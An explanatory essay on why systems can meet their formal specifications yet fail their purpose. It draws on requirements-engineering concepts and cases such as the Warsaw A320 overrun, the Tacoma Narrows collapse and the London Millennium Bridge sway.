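# Why a system can meet its formal specification and still fail at the problem it was built for

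## What does it mean for a system to meet its specification?

A specification is a written statement of how a system must behave. Programmers build from it, and testers check the finished product against it. A system meets its specification when its behaviour satisfies every condition in it, which is a narrower achievement than solving the problem the system was built for. *The meaning of requirements*, by the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), describes failures in which the computer runs correctly and the software satisfies its specification, but the results are not what anyone intended and may be disastrous.

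Most of the vocabulary for such failures comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with finding out what a system is for and writing it down. Its ideas apply just as well to a bridge or a smoke alarm.

### One front door

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) explains the main terms using the example of a door that opens with a password. A household version is a family's front door fitted with an electronic keypad lock.

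*Intent* is what the people responsible for a system want it to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it down. The family wants its members and their guests to come and go easily, and everyone else to stay outside. It also wants things that nobody would think to mention to the locksmith. A grandmother with stiff fingers should be able to work the keys, a flat battery should not lock a child out, and the door should open from the inside during a fire.

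Even members of a family may want different things from a lock, and such differences are a bigger problem in a large organisation. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) imagines a chain of instructions. The people want peace. The President takes this to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. The order passes through weapons designers, computer companies and engineers to a technician, who has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a particular wire. Smith asks whose intention counts if a correct system is one that does what somebody intended. He does not answer, and a specification cannot settle the question because somebody in the chain had to write it.

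A *requirement* is a written condition on the world that the system is meant to bring about. The family might write, "Only residents and their guests enter by the front door." This sentence mentions people and a doorway but no keypad. As Jackson points out, people can state a requirement without any reference to the machine that will satisfy it. The family's requirement also records only part of the intent, since it leaves out the grandmother, the battery and the fire.

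The lock cannot work from that sentence because it cannot sense who is a resident. It can only register key presses and move a bolt. A *specification* is therefore a written condition on the system's behaviour at its boundary with the world, precise enough to build and check against. For the lock, it might be: "When someone enters the correct four-digit code, withdraw the bolt within one second; otherwise keep the bolt closed." The lock can detect or do everything this specification mentions.

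The *program* is the set of instructions on the chip inside the lock for reading a key press, storing the digit, comparing four digits with the saved code, and running the motor. According to Smith, a specification describes what proper behaviour would be, while a program has to lay out, step by step, how to achieve it. Dozens of different programs could satisfy the lock's specification.

The step from a specification about key presses to a requirement about residents depends on assumptions about the world: residents and guests know the code, remember it, and tell nobody else, and the door swings shut behind them. Together these assumptions form the *environment model*. Jackson distinguishes requirements from these assumptions by grammatical mood. A requirement expresses a wish that the machine is there to make true, while a statement in the environment model asserts something that is true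 whatever the machine does.

The *world* is the set of actual conditions in which people use the system, including ones nobody foresaw, such as the teenager who texts the code to his friends. Easterbrook's own example is a password system that works well in an office, where people are used to keeping passwords secret, but fails entirely in a care home for the elderly, where residents share their passwords because they can never remember them. The program and the specification are the same in both places. Only the world differs, which makes the environment model false in the care home.

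### Two words that authors use differently

The literature uses "requirement" and "specification" in several incompatible ways. Jackson lists statements that all arguably count as requirements: that the computer weigh no more than 0.25 kg, that the programmers write in the language Ada, that a steering committee formally accept the specification, and that the system produce a monthly report of outstanding debts. He then narrows the word to conditions on the environment and treats a specification as a restricted kind of requirement. Berry (2004), in *Requirements Iceberg*, reproduces a definition from the engineering body IEEE that gives "requirement" three meanings: something a user needs in order to solve a problem, something a system must have to satisfy a contract or standard, and a document that records such a need or condition. Easterbrook adds that an IEEE standard on requirements documents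 and a well-known textbook by Suzanne and James Robertson do not distinguish requirements from specifications.

According to *The engineering roles of requirements and specification*, practitioners often confuse requirements with specifications, which obstructs validation because it leaves unclear what they should validate and against what.

From here on, a requirement is a written condition on the world, and a specification is a written condition on the system's behaviour. Intent is what people want, written or not. The environment model also has other names. Jackson writes of "environment assertions" and Easterbrook of "domain properties". Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's definitions, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises for students, use "domain assumption". The differences between these terms do not matter here.

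### Building it right and building the right thing

In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation with two questions, which are quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?", and for validation it is "am I building the right product?"

Verifying the lock takes one tedious afternoon. A tester can enter all 10,000 four-digit codes and confirm that exactly one draws back the bolt within a second. Validating it means finding out whether a lock that behaves this way is the one the family needed. The tester can't learn that by entering codes, and would have to talk to the grandmother, ask about fires, and find out what the teenager does with the code.

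Easterbrook splits the work more finely, into four checks:

1. Does the program, running on its computer, satisfy the specification?
2. Does the specification achieve the requirements, provided that the environment model holds?
3. Did the developers discover and understand all the relevant requirements?
4. Did they discover and understand all the relevant facts about the environment?

He counts the first two as verification and the last two as validation. Below, "verification" covers only the first check, the comparison of a system with its specification, because that is what a test suite or a proof checker normally performs. "Validation" covers the rest. (The reasoning behind the second check has a formal structure of its own, which the next section sets out.)

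People can also agree more readily on the result of the first check than on the results of the others. Easterbrook writes that if the specification is precise enough, the result does not depend on the tester's opinions, and a machine could run the test. The second check could in principle be just as objective, but writing down requirements and assumptions precisely enough is hard and perhaps expensive, so people usually do this check by hand, if at all. The last two are subjective by nature. Two competent people can disagree about whether the residents of a building really keep their codes secret, or whether the locksmith needs to account for the grandmother's fingers.

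### Smith's factoring program

Smith gives a very small example of a system that passes verification and fails its user. Somebody wants a program that splits a number into two factors, and specifies that, given a number C, it must produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The specification gives no method for factoring a number such as 5,332,114. The programmer supplies one, such as trying pairs of numbers until one works, and then proves that the program meets the specification.

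Confident in the proof, the programmer enters 14 and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The programmer inspects the code and finds that it returns 1 and C for any input C.

The proof is correct. If A = 1 and B = C, then A × B = 1 × C = C, which is all the specification requires. The person wanted factors other than 1 and the number itself, but forgot to write that down.

Smith therefore revises the specification to require A and B such that A ≠ 1, B ≠ 1 and A × B = C. This rules out 1 and 14, in either order. The program must also change, because its old answer now violates the specification. But a new program could return −1 and −14. These meet the revised specification, since neither is 1 and their product is 14, but they are still not what was intended.

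Smith stops there, but more repairs are possible. His specification says "numbers", not "whole numbers", so it also allows fractions.

| Condition on A and B, besides A × B = C | What the change fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 and 14 |
| Neither is 1 (Smith's repair) | 1 and 14 | −1 and −14 |
| Both are greater than 1 | −1 and −14 | 2.5 and 5.6 |
| Both are whole numbers greater than 1 | 2.5 and 5.6 | No answer exists for 13 |
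| As above, or report that no such pair exists | The input 13 | How long the program may take |

The specification in the fourth row rules out the last bad answer for 14, leaving only the correct pair, 2 and 7, but it permits no answer at all for 13 or any other prime. Given a prime, a program that simply tries pair after pair might run for ever. The looser versions did not have this defect, since 1 and 13 satisfied the original, and −1 and −13 satisfied Smith's repair.

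A mathematician could write an adequate specification for factoring in a couple of lines, and a toy example cannot show how often real specifications go wrong. The failure here comes entirely from the difference between what somebody wanted and what they wrote. Factoring has practically no environment, so no teenager passes the code around and no assumption about the world can turn out false. The programmer found the error by running the program and looking at the answer, already knowing what it ought to have been. Smith grants that constructing a proof often exposes slips of this sort, because it forces people to spell out their assumptions. But the finished proof establishes only that the program and specification agree, which he would rather call "relative consistency" than correctness.

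### Three ways to find a stranger in the hall

A family comes downstairs one morning and finds a stranger in the hall, who came in by the front door. From the stairs, they can't tell which of three different things has gone wrong.

Perhaps the program compares only the first three digits of the code, and the stranger got those right by luck. The specification required the bolt to stay closed unless someone entered the correct code, so the program violated it. This kind of error is a *bug*, and the remedy is to correct the program, not the specification. Jackson's real example is the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose failures he attributes to relatively straightforward programming errors. Not every bug does harm. If the bolt takes 1.2 seconds to withdraw instead of the specified one second, the lock has violated its specification, but the family won't notice.

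Or perhaps the stranger got the correct code from a friend of the teenager and typed it in. The lock then did exactly what its specification requires, but the problem remains. This is a *specification failure*. Testing the lock more thoroughly will not help, because it has already passed. A verification engineer writing on the blog of Foretellix, a company that works on the safety of self-driving vehicles, describes a real case in which a delivery robot stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing. Nobody had thought to write down that a robot can be dangerous while doing nothing. He calls such cases "spec bugs", distinguishes them from "implementation bugs", and says that in his experience spec bugs are the ones that kill projects and people. He gives no count to support this, and his company's business is finding such faults. His distinction still holds, though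 "bug" will keep its narrower sense below.

The third possibility is that the lock served the family well for two years, until they began renting the spare room to guests, each of whom went home knowing the code. The program met its specification, and the specification was adequate on the day of delivery, but the problem later changed. The lock may well have helped to change it, since a keypad makes it easy to let people in without handing over keys. Easterbrook regards such change as normal, because delivering a system alters the situation it was designed for, and users who see even a prototype think of new things they want it to do.

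There is no sharp line between a changed problem and a specification failure. Jackson says the environment model should describe the world as it will be once the machine is in operation, not as it was before. By that standard, a change the designers should have predicted counts as an error in their model, and the locksmith should perhaps have asked about the spare room. But Jackson concedes that some effects of a new system are very hard to predict, notoriously those on traffic patterns and human habits.

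## Where can the argument from specification to solved problem break?

A locksmith who promises that only residents and their guests will come through a keypad door is arguing from what the lock does and what he believes about the household. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave this kind of argument a standard form in a series of papers in the 1990s. Zave sums up one result of that work by saying that, for requirements, only the environment matters.

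### The argument in symbols

The form fits on one line:

S, M ⊢ R

R is the requirement on the world, S is the specification of the machine's behaviour, and M is the environment model. The comma means "together with". The turnstile symbol, ⊢, means that one can deduce the statement on its right from the statements on its left.

The boundary between the machine and the world consists of events and states that belong to both, which Jackson calls shared phenomena. Examples are a key press, which the person at the door controls, and the position of the bolt, which the lock controls. S may mention only shared phenomena, so a programmer can build the lock without knowing who lives in the house. Jackson expects a finished specification to reduce to two kinds of instruction: make an event happen within a certain time whenever a condition holds, or prevent an event whenever a condition holds.

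R usually concerns things outside the boundary, such as who is a resident. Statements about keys and bolts imply nothing about residents, so the argument needs M.

Jackson asks that R follow from S and M with no further knowledge of the environment, because otherwise a solution can depend on an assumption nobody wrote down. Suppose the locksmith forgets to list the assumption that the door swings shut behind each visitor. If the door happens to have a spring, the lock will still keep strangers out, but R does not follow from S and M because neither includes the fact that the door closes. A family that later removed the spring would have no warning that their security depended on it.

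S and M must also be consistent with each other. A contradiction entails every statement, so a locksmith who assumed that the bolt had rusted solid but specified that it withdraw on the correct code could "prove" any requirement. In their university lecture slides, *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) make consistency a separate check.

### A lift that stops a quarter of an inch short

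Jackson works through an example with real quantities. The customer for a lift requires that it come to a floor when someone presses the button there. The controller cannot move the car directly. It can set the direction of a motor, switch the motor on or off, and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson lists several facts about the equipment, including these:

- With the motor on and set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
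- The sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- When the motor switches off, a rising car travels another 8 inches and halts.

The specification for an elevator's upward trip is to set the motor upwards, switch it on, wait for the sensor at the wanted floor to come on, and switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car then coasts for 8 inches and stops 0.25 inches below the floor, which is close enough for people to step out. Without knowing how far the car coasts, nobody could work out from the specification where it would stop.

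Writing M down can also show that no specification can solve the problem. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. A conventional lift cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, or who has just left. No controller can make up for this, so the customer needs different equipment in the lift.

### Lufthansa 2904 in the textbooks

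On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died. The accident became a standard teaching example in requirements engineering, and van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* credits the example to Jackson's 1995 book.

The usual example is reverse thrust, in which the engines direct their exhaust forwards to slow the aircraft. This is useful on a runway but catastrophic in the air, so the aircraft locks it out until landing, which it has to infer from its sensors. Atlee and colleagues set out the argument in four statements.

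| | Statement | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway | False |
| S | Reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft detects wheel pulses | True |
| M, assumption 1 | The aircraft detects wheel pulses if and only if the wheels are turning | True |
| M, assumption 2 | The wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway | False |

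R follows from the other three by substitution. Reverse thrust is available exactly when there are pulses, there are pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

At Warsaw the tyres aquaplaned, sliding over water on the runway without gripping. In the textbook account, the aircraft was therefore moving on the runway while its wheels were not turning, so there were no pulses and reverse thrust stayed locked. The machine did what S required, but the second assumption was false. Van Lamsweerde identifies the same false assumption, though he writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from it.

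O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, describes a variant in which the brakes failed to work for nine seconds after landing. It adds that the inquiry found no errors in the control system and that the software had operated according to its specification.

The second assumption has another weakness that the accident did not expose. An aircraft's wheels are still spinning just after takeoff, so a machine built to the textbook specification, unlike the real A320, would make reverse thrust available in the air.

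### What the braking systems depended on

*Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (Ladkin, 1995) reproduces the braking pages of the pilots' operating manual and analyses them as if they were a specification. The aircraft had three ways of slowing down on the ground, each with its own condition. Two of these conditions depended on the struts, the shock absorbers in the landing gear legs, which shorten under the aircraft's weight.

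| System | What it does | Condition for working, once the pilots have selected it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Panels on the wings rise and destroy lift, which puts weight on the wheels | Weight compresses both main struts, or the wheels on both main legs exceed 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Engine exhaust goes forwards | Weight compresses both main struts |
| Wheel brakes | Brakes slow the wheels | The wheels on both main legs reach 80% of a reference speed that a computer calculates |

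Wheel speed plays no part in the condition for the reversers, so the textbook has the right argument with the wrong sensor. A corrected version reads:

- R: The reversers can deploy if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.
- S: The reversers can deploy if and only if both main struts signal that they are compressed.
- M, assumption 1: A strut signals compression if and only if it is compressed.
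- M, assumption 2: Both main struts are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.

The second assumption is again false. The pilots were banking to the right against a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres past the start of the runway. The left wheels made proper contact nine seconds later, after the aircraft had covered another 755 metres. According to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the left leg had not compressed enough for the computer to register a landing, which delayed the spoilers and reversers by about nine seconds. The wheel brakes took roughly four seconds more. The pilots could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

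The spoilers had a second route, through wheel speed, which looks like a safeguard against exactly this problem. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, explains why it did not help. The aircraft was moving so fast that its wings still carried most of its weight. At 152 knots, by his estimate, lift supported 51.5 tonnes and only 7.3 tonnes rested on the wheels, while a single strut needs about 6.3 tonnes before it starts to compress. Lightly loaded tyres are also more likely to aquaplane, and wheels that aquaplane do not spin up to 72 knots. The same excess speed therefore defeated both conditions. Even if the aircraft had landed with its wings level, Leyman calculates, the spoilers would have waited about four seconds. (He gives the reversers the same two routes as the spoilers, which does not match the manual, but his explanation does not depend on that.)

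Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* proposes a naming convention that would make such assumptions easier to see. According to the manual, the spoilers extend at "MLG touch down", where MLG stands for main landing gear. A pilot might take this to mean the moment when the wheels meet the runway, but the computer has only the signals from its sensors. Ladkin recommends that each variable representing a condition in the environment be paired with a second variable that has "sensed" in front of its name. "Touchdown" then belongs to the vocabulary of R, and "sensed touchdown" to the vocabulary of S. Any claim that the two always agree has to go into M, where somebody can question it.

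### Wind, speed and the crew

The delay only partly explains why the aircraft failed to stop. The control tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, along the approach. Following their airline's practice, they flew faster than normal. They had been told to expect a light headwind, but as they came over the runway they had a tailwind of about 15 knots, above the landing limit of 10. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident. They added that the design of the braking systems and the manual's lack of information about longer landing distances had also affected what the crew did.

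Leyman built a numerical model of the landing to see how much each factor mattered. With everything as it was that day, the aircraft in his model stops about 3,160 metres from the start of the runway, but only 2,830 metres were available. He then changed one factor at a time.

| Single change | Stopping point |
|---|---|
| The spoilers and brakes start without delay | 2,745 m |
| The approach speed is no more than 20 knots above normal, the airline's maximum | 2,700 m |
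| The runway has the friction of an ordinary wet runway | 2,910 m |
| The tailwind is at the 10-knot limit | 2,955 m |

Either of the first two changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway. The third does not look sufficient, but better grip would also have spun the wheels up and released the spoilers earlier, and when Leyman includes this effect he gets about 2,350 metres. He concludes that singling out one cause is not useful. Leyman had previous connections with Airbus. He also had to estimate some of the aerodynamic values, so the differences of a few dozen metres mean little. But his model reproduces the recorded landing closely. It puts the aircraft at 2,828 metres when it had slowed to 70 knots, and the actual figure was 2,830.

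Blaming the crew and blaming the braking logic both concern assumptions in M, so the two explanations are less opposed than they seem. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes claims about how the physical world behaves from expectations, which are assumptions that people will act in a certain way. "Both struts compress when the aircraft is on the runway" is a claim about the physical world. "The crew will not land with more than 10 knots of tailwind" is an expectation, and the braking software cannot enforce it. Both were false at Warsaw, and the failure of the second helped make the first false.

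### Four places to break

Four conditions must hold for a program to satisfy the customer. I stands for intent and W for the world as it actually is.

1. The program satisfies S.
2. S and M together imply R.
3. M is true of W.
4. Whenever R holds, the people responsible get what they want, which is I.

If the program satisfies S and M is true of W, then everything on the left of the turnstile is true. R then follows from the second condition, and I from the fourth. So if a system fails the people it was built for, at least one of the four conditions does not hold.

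Jackson's lift can fail in each of these ways. In the first, a bug makes the controller switch the motor off half a second late whenever two people press buttons at once, and no tester tries that combination. In the second, the designer confuses the sensor turning on with the sensor turning off. The sensor turns off when the car is 0.25 inches above the floor, and the car then coasts 8 inches and stops 8.25 inches too high. The program has no bugs and every fact in M is true, but R does not follow from them.

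In the third case, the brake wears until the car coasts for 12 inches and stops 3.75 inches above the floor, although the controller behaves exactly as it did when delivered. The fourth case can happen without a mechanical fault. The customer asked that the lift come when somebody presses the button, and a lift that comes after twenty minutes meets that requirement.

A broken condition does not always cause harm straight away. The aircraft that crashed at Warsaw had already completed more than 6,700 flights, and the assumption about its struts was just as false on those. None of the earlier landings had combined that much speed with that much water and a touchdown on one leg.

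### Requirement, model and evaluation gaps

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts these failures into three gaps. The paper is about software written by AI agents, but it stresses that people in software engineering and other fields recognised the gaps decades ago. It uses some of the same letters as Jackson, which can be confusing.

| Term | Letter used above | Jackson | Krentsel and colleagues |
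|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | I | – | I |
| Requirement | R | R | R |
| Specification | S | S | R |
| Environment model | M | E | M |
| World | W | – | W |
| Program | – | – | P |
| Evaluator | – | – | E |

An evaluator is whatever decides that a system passes, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human reviewer. Krentsel and colleagues use R for any written record of the required behaviour, from a product document to a formal specification, so the specification has no separate letter.

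The *requirement gap* is the difference between the written requirement and the intent behind it, and it corresponds to the fourth condition. Krentsel and colleagues describe four ways it arises. People may leave something out, as the lift's customer did with waiting time. They may write something ambiguous, such as an instruction to prioritise VIP traffic, which can mean one thing to a company's network engineers and another to its billing department. They may write requirements that conflict, such as a strict limit on response time and a rule that the system encrypt every request. Or what they want may change after they write it down.

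The *model gap* is the difference between the environment model and the world, and it corresponds to the third condition. It includes false assumptions about the conditions in which the program runs, like the ones about the struts, and false assumptions about the evaluator's view of the program. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a test that replaces an outside service with a stand-in that lacks the real service's limit on requests.

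An *evaluation gap* occurs when an evaluator accepts a program that violates the requirements under conditions the environment model allows, usually because the tests did not cover all those conditions. The bug with two simultaneous button presses is an example. The confused sensor is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the evaluator compares. If the customer's requirement is on record but the evaluator checks only that the program matches S, the error is an evaluation gap, because the program passes despite violating R under conditions that M allows. If S is the only record of what people wanted, the error is a requirement gap.

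Van Lamsweerde's main example raises a similar difficulty. A car releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator to move off. On a hot day the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up, and the handbrake releases. If the written requirement was "release the handbrake when the driver wants to start", the car violated it because of a false assumption, and the fault is a model gap. If it was "release the handbrake when the engine speeds up", the car met its requirement, and the fault is a requirement gap. The car rolls the same way in both cases. The labels describe how a failure relates to a set of documents, so two investigators can agree about what happened and still label it differently.

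All three gaps can produce a *false acceptance*, in which an evaluator passes a system that would violate intent under some condition of real use. A system can also fail in use without a false acceptance. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program for a graphics processor that passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update leaves it too little memory. The evaluator made no mistake in passing the program, because the driver changed afterwards.

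### Repairing one gap at a time

Each gap needs its own fix, as the Warsaw landing shows. According to Leyman, the later Airbus A330 and A340 unlock their braking systems when one main leg and the nose leg are on the ground. Flight 2904 would have met that rule three seconds after first contact instead of nine. The rule rests on an assumption that is more often true, so it narrows the model gap.

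It does not address the requirement gap. R covers only when the reversers can deploy, but everybody on board also wanted the aircraft to stop before the end of the runway. If a crew touched down fast enough and far enough along, the aircraft could overrun even with every braking system working at once and R satisfied throughout. Adding stopping on the runway to R would not change whether a strut compresses or how wet the runway is, and the argument for the stronger requirement would need new assumptions about speed, wind and water.

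A proof that the program obeys its specification would close only the evaluation gap, and only for the requirements and assumptions already written down. Krentsel and colleagues similarly argue that, for a data store that passed its tests without storing the data, more realistic test data would narrow the model gap but would not supply the missing requirement to store anything. A further question is whether anyone can ever certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed.

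Repairing one part of the argument can weaken another. When S and M do not imply R, Atlee and colleagues list three remedies: strengthen the specification, strengthen the assumptions and prove that they are valid, or weaken the requirement in consultation with the customer. Strengthening the assumptions is the easiest remedy if people skip the validity proof. An engineer who cannot show that the reversers will deploy on landing can add "both struts always compress at touchdown" to M. The deduction then succeeds on paper, but the model gap is wider than before.

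## How could bridge-design software pass every check and still produce a bad bridge?

A town uses a program to design a footbridge across a river 40 metres wide. The program's specification is to return the lightest steel bridge that meets two limits. Under a full crowd, the steel must not yield (bend permanently), and the middle of the bridge must not sag too far. The town and the program are imaginary, but the formulas are the standard ones for a beam.

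### A footbridge within both limits

The bridge is a single beam supported at each end. A full crowd is about twenty people per metre of bridge, which weighs 15 kilonewtons per metre, and the bridge itself has a mass of 1,000 kg per metre. The program uses a common steel that yields at a stress of 355 megapascals (MPa). The bridge may sag by at most 1/360 of its span, or 111 mm.

The sag under the crowd is

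5wL⁴ / (384EJ)

Here w is the weight of the crowd per metre, L is the span, and E is the stiffness of steel, 210 gigapascals. J measures how much steel the cross-section has and how far that steel lies from the middle of the beam's depth. (Engineers call J the second moment of area and usually write it as I, but here I stands for intent.) The program removes steel, which reduces J, until the bridge sags by exactly 111 mm. At that point J is about 0.0214 m⁴.

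The program then calculates the stress. If the beam is 1.6 metres deep, the crowd and the bridge's own weight together produce about 185 MPa at the beam's top and bottom edges, roughly half of what the steel can withstand. Both checks pass, and the program has no bugs.

It never calculated how the bridge moves. If someone pushes a beam down and lets go, it bounces at its natural frequency, which is

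(π / 2L²) × √(EJ / m)

where m is the mass per metre. This bridge bounces about 2.1 times a second. People walk at about two steps a second, so their feet push the deck in time with its own bounce, much as a parent pushes a child on a swing.

| Quantity | Limit | This design |
|---|---|---|
| Sag under a full crowd | 111 mm | 111 mm |
| Greatest stress | 355 MPa | 185 MPa |
| Natural frequency | None | 2.1 Hz (bounces per second) |

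Suppose one person marches on the spot in the middle of the bridge, with a force that varies by 280 newtons either way, and that the bridge loses energy slowly, with a damping ratio of 0.5%. A steady push of 280 newtons would bend the bridge by less than a tenth of a millimetre. The same push, repeated at the bridge's natural frequency, builds up to a movement a hundred times as large. The deck moves about 8 mm up and 8 mm down, twice a second, and accelerates at up to a seventh of the acceleration of gravity. This movement is still far below the 111 mm limit on sag.

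The sag limit gives some protection against shaking, since a stiffer bridge sags less and also bounces faster. If a bridge only just meets the limit, the two formulas make its natural frequency proportional to 1/√L. With the same crowd and the same mass per metre, a 7-metre bridge would bounce at 5 Hz, well above walking pace. A master's dissertation, *The design of flexible footbridges for synchronous lateral loading* (2008), classes a footbridge as flexible if its vertical natural frequency is 5 Hz or less. An engineer who had built only short bridges might therefore have found the sag limit enough every time, until their first long bridge shook. To reach 5 Hz, the 40-metre bridge would have to be nearly six times as stiff, so that it sagged by only 19 mm.

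### What nobody told the program

In an interview for Spector and Gifford's *A Computer Science Perspective of Bridge Design* (1986), the bridge engineer Gerard Fox listed what people require of a bridge. It should have wide enough lanes, safe barriers and good lighting. It should not fall down or vibrate enough to scare people. It should also look pleasing and resist corrosion for decades, all at the best possible cost. The town's program checks only strength, sag and weight, so a design could pass every check and still fail to meet other requirements on Fox's list.

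The footbridge meets the written requirement but not the town's intent, so it has a requirement gap. If the town had instead required a bridge that was "comfortable to walk on", and its engineer had assumed that any bridge within the sag limit is comfortable, the same shaking would be a model gap.

A second engineer might not notice the problem. At Fox's firm, somebody who had not worked on the design checked and signed every calculation sheet. Fox still thought the checking could be more rigorous, because a checker can go over what the designer did without looking for what the designer left out. A checker who reworks the calculations for the footbridge will get the same 111 mm and 185 MPa and sign the sheet.

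Suppose the town adds a minimum frequency to the specification. The program returns a stiffer bridge that does not shake. But its main beam might be a closed steel tube too narrow for a welder to reach inside, or a single 40-metre piece that no lorry can get round the last bend before the river. The calculations are still correct, but nobody can build the bridge. Fox says that designers occasionally fail to anticipate the tolerances a material needs, and that such problems appear only during construction, because a design can't allow for every material and technique.

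The software could also produce a sound design for a bridge in the wrong place. If the bridge is built two kilometres downstream of where people want to cross, nobody uses it. The site is one of the program's inputs, so better structural analysis would not expose the mistake. Someone would have to ask people where they were going.

### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

Real structures have failed in similar ways. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, allowed for winds of 120 mph, according to STRUCTURE, a magazine for structural engineers. The bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940 in a wind of about 42 mph.

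Clark Eldridge's original design would have cost $11 million and used trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck. Leon Moisseiff, one of the leading suspension bridge designers of the time, replaced it with a $6.4 million design that used solid girders 8 feet deep. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, Moisseiff's design fully met the requirements of accepted theory.

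The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had rippled up and down in the wind since its construction. On the morning it collapsed, it was rippling 38 times a minute. Shortly after ten o'clock, a band on one of the main cables slipped, and the deck began to twist, tilting 45 degrees to each side 12 times a minute. According to *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015), a 600-foot section of roadway fell at 11:02, and almost all the rest of the main span fell about six minutes later.

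*The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the report of a federal investigation, found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces (steady pushes), including wind, that designers usually considered. It also found that the usual criteria for rigidity against static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones. The imaginary footbridge had the same problem. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints the report's conclusions.

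The twisting motion at Tacoma grew ever more strongly as the wind got faster, according to a 1991 analysis by the engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan. A resonant response would have peaked when the rhythm of the push matched the deck's natural frequency. For decades, physics textbooks explained the collapse as resonance, with the wind pushing the deck at its natural frequency as the marcher does on the footbridge, but Olson and colleagues describe how later authors rejected this explanation.

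Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a simplified version of the mathematics. If θ is the angle through which the deck has twisted, its motion follows

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

The number b is the bridge's own damping, which removes energy from the motion. The number a, which depends on the wind speed, represents the energy the wind adds as the deck twists, and ω sets the frequency of the twisting. The size of the swings changes over time as e^(kt), where k = (a − b)/2. In a light wind, a is less than b, so k is negative and any twist dies away. Once a exceeds b, the swings grow exponentially. This can happen even in a steady wind, because the deck's movement sets the timing of the wind's push. Engineers call this *flutter*.

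Specialists still argue about the details, and WSDOT treats the exact cause as unsettled. But according to STRUCTURE, the span's length, lightness, shallow depth and narrow width are contributing factors in every theory.

This was a model gap. The bridge had to withstand high winds, but it failed at about a third of its design wind speed because the environment model left out how wind can affect a flexible deck that is already moving. Engineers had once had this knowledge. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, published a survey of more than a century of suspension bridge failures and wrote that engineers had "simply forgotten" the earlier trouble with wind. The last major failure before this one had been in 1889.

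### The London Millennium Bridge, 2000

The London Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. When the crowd was large, the deck swayed sideways so much that people had trouble walking and held on to the railings. The bridge closed two days later.

In Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, the engineering firm that designed the bridge, report that its vertical movement was within normal limits and matched the designers' predictions. The frequency check that the imaginary program lacked would therefore not have revealed the problem. The natural frequencies for sideways movement were 0.49 Hz on the centre span, 0.77 Hz on the south span and 1.05 Hz on the north span. Walkers push left with one foot and right with the other,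 so they complete a sideways cycle about once a second, or 1 Hz.

Designers had paid little attention to this push. It is about a tenth as strong as the vertical one, and they assumed that pushes from people walking out of step would have a negligible effect, according to *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021).

After the closure, Arup ran laboratory tests and put crowds on the bridge itself, starting with 100 people in July 2000. The results fitted a simple rule:

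F = K × V

F is the average sideways force from each walker, V is the sideways speed of the deck, and K is a constant. The faster the deck moves, the harder people push it in the direction it is already moving. Each walker therefore cancels some of the bridge's damping, as the wind did at Tacoma. If the bridge has damping c and each walker cancels an amount s, the damping falls to zero when the number of walkers reaches c/s. If that number is 200, a crowd of 190 would notice very little, but with a crowd of 210 each sway would be bigger than the last.

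Researchers disagree about why people push in this way. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith write that walkers fall into step with the deck because it is more comfortable. Belykh and colleagues argue that any falling into step results from the swaying rather than starting it. They explain that people who keep to their own pace still move their feet to keep their balance, which on average feeds energy into the sway. They cite evidence from nearly 30 bridges. In the study they consider most definitive, only about 20% of the crowd walked in time with the deck. On either account, walkers reduce the damping. Arup added damping to the bridge, mostly with 37 devices that work like shock absorbers, and it reopened in 2002.

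The Millennium Bridge also had a model gap. Its designers had modeled how people walk on a still surface, but the bridge's movement changed how they walked.

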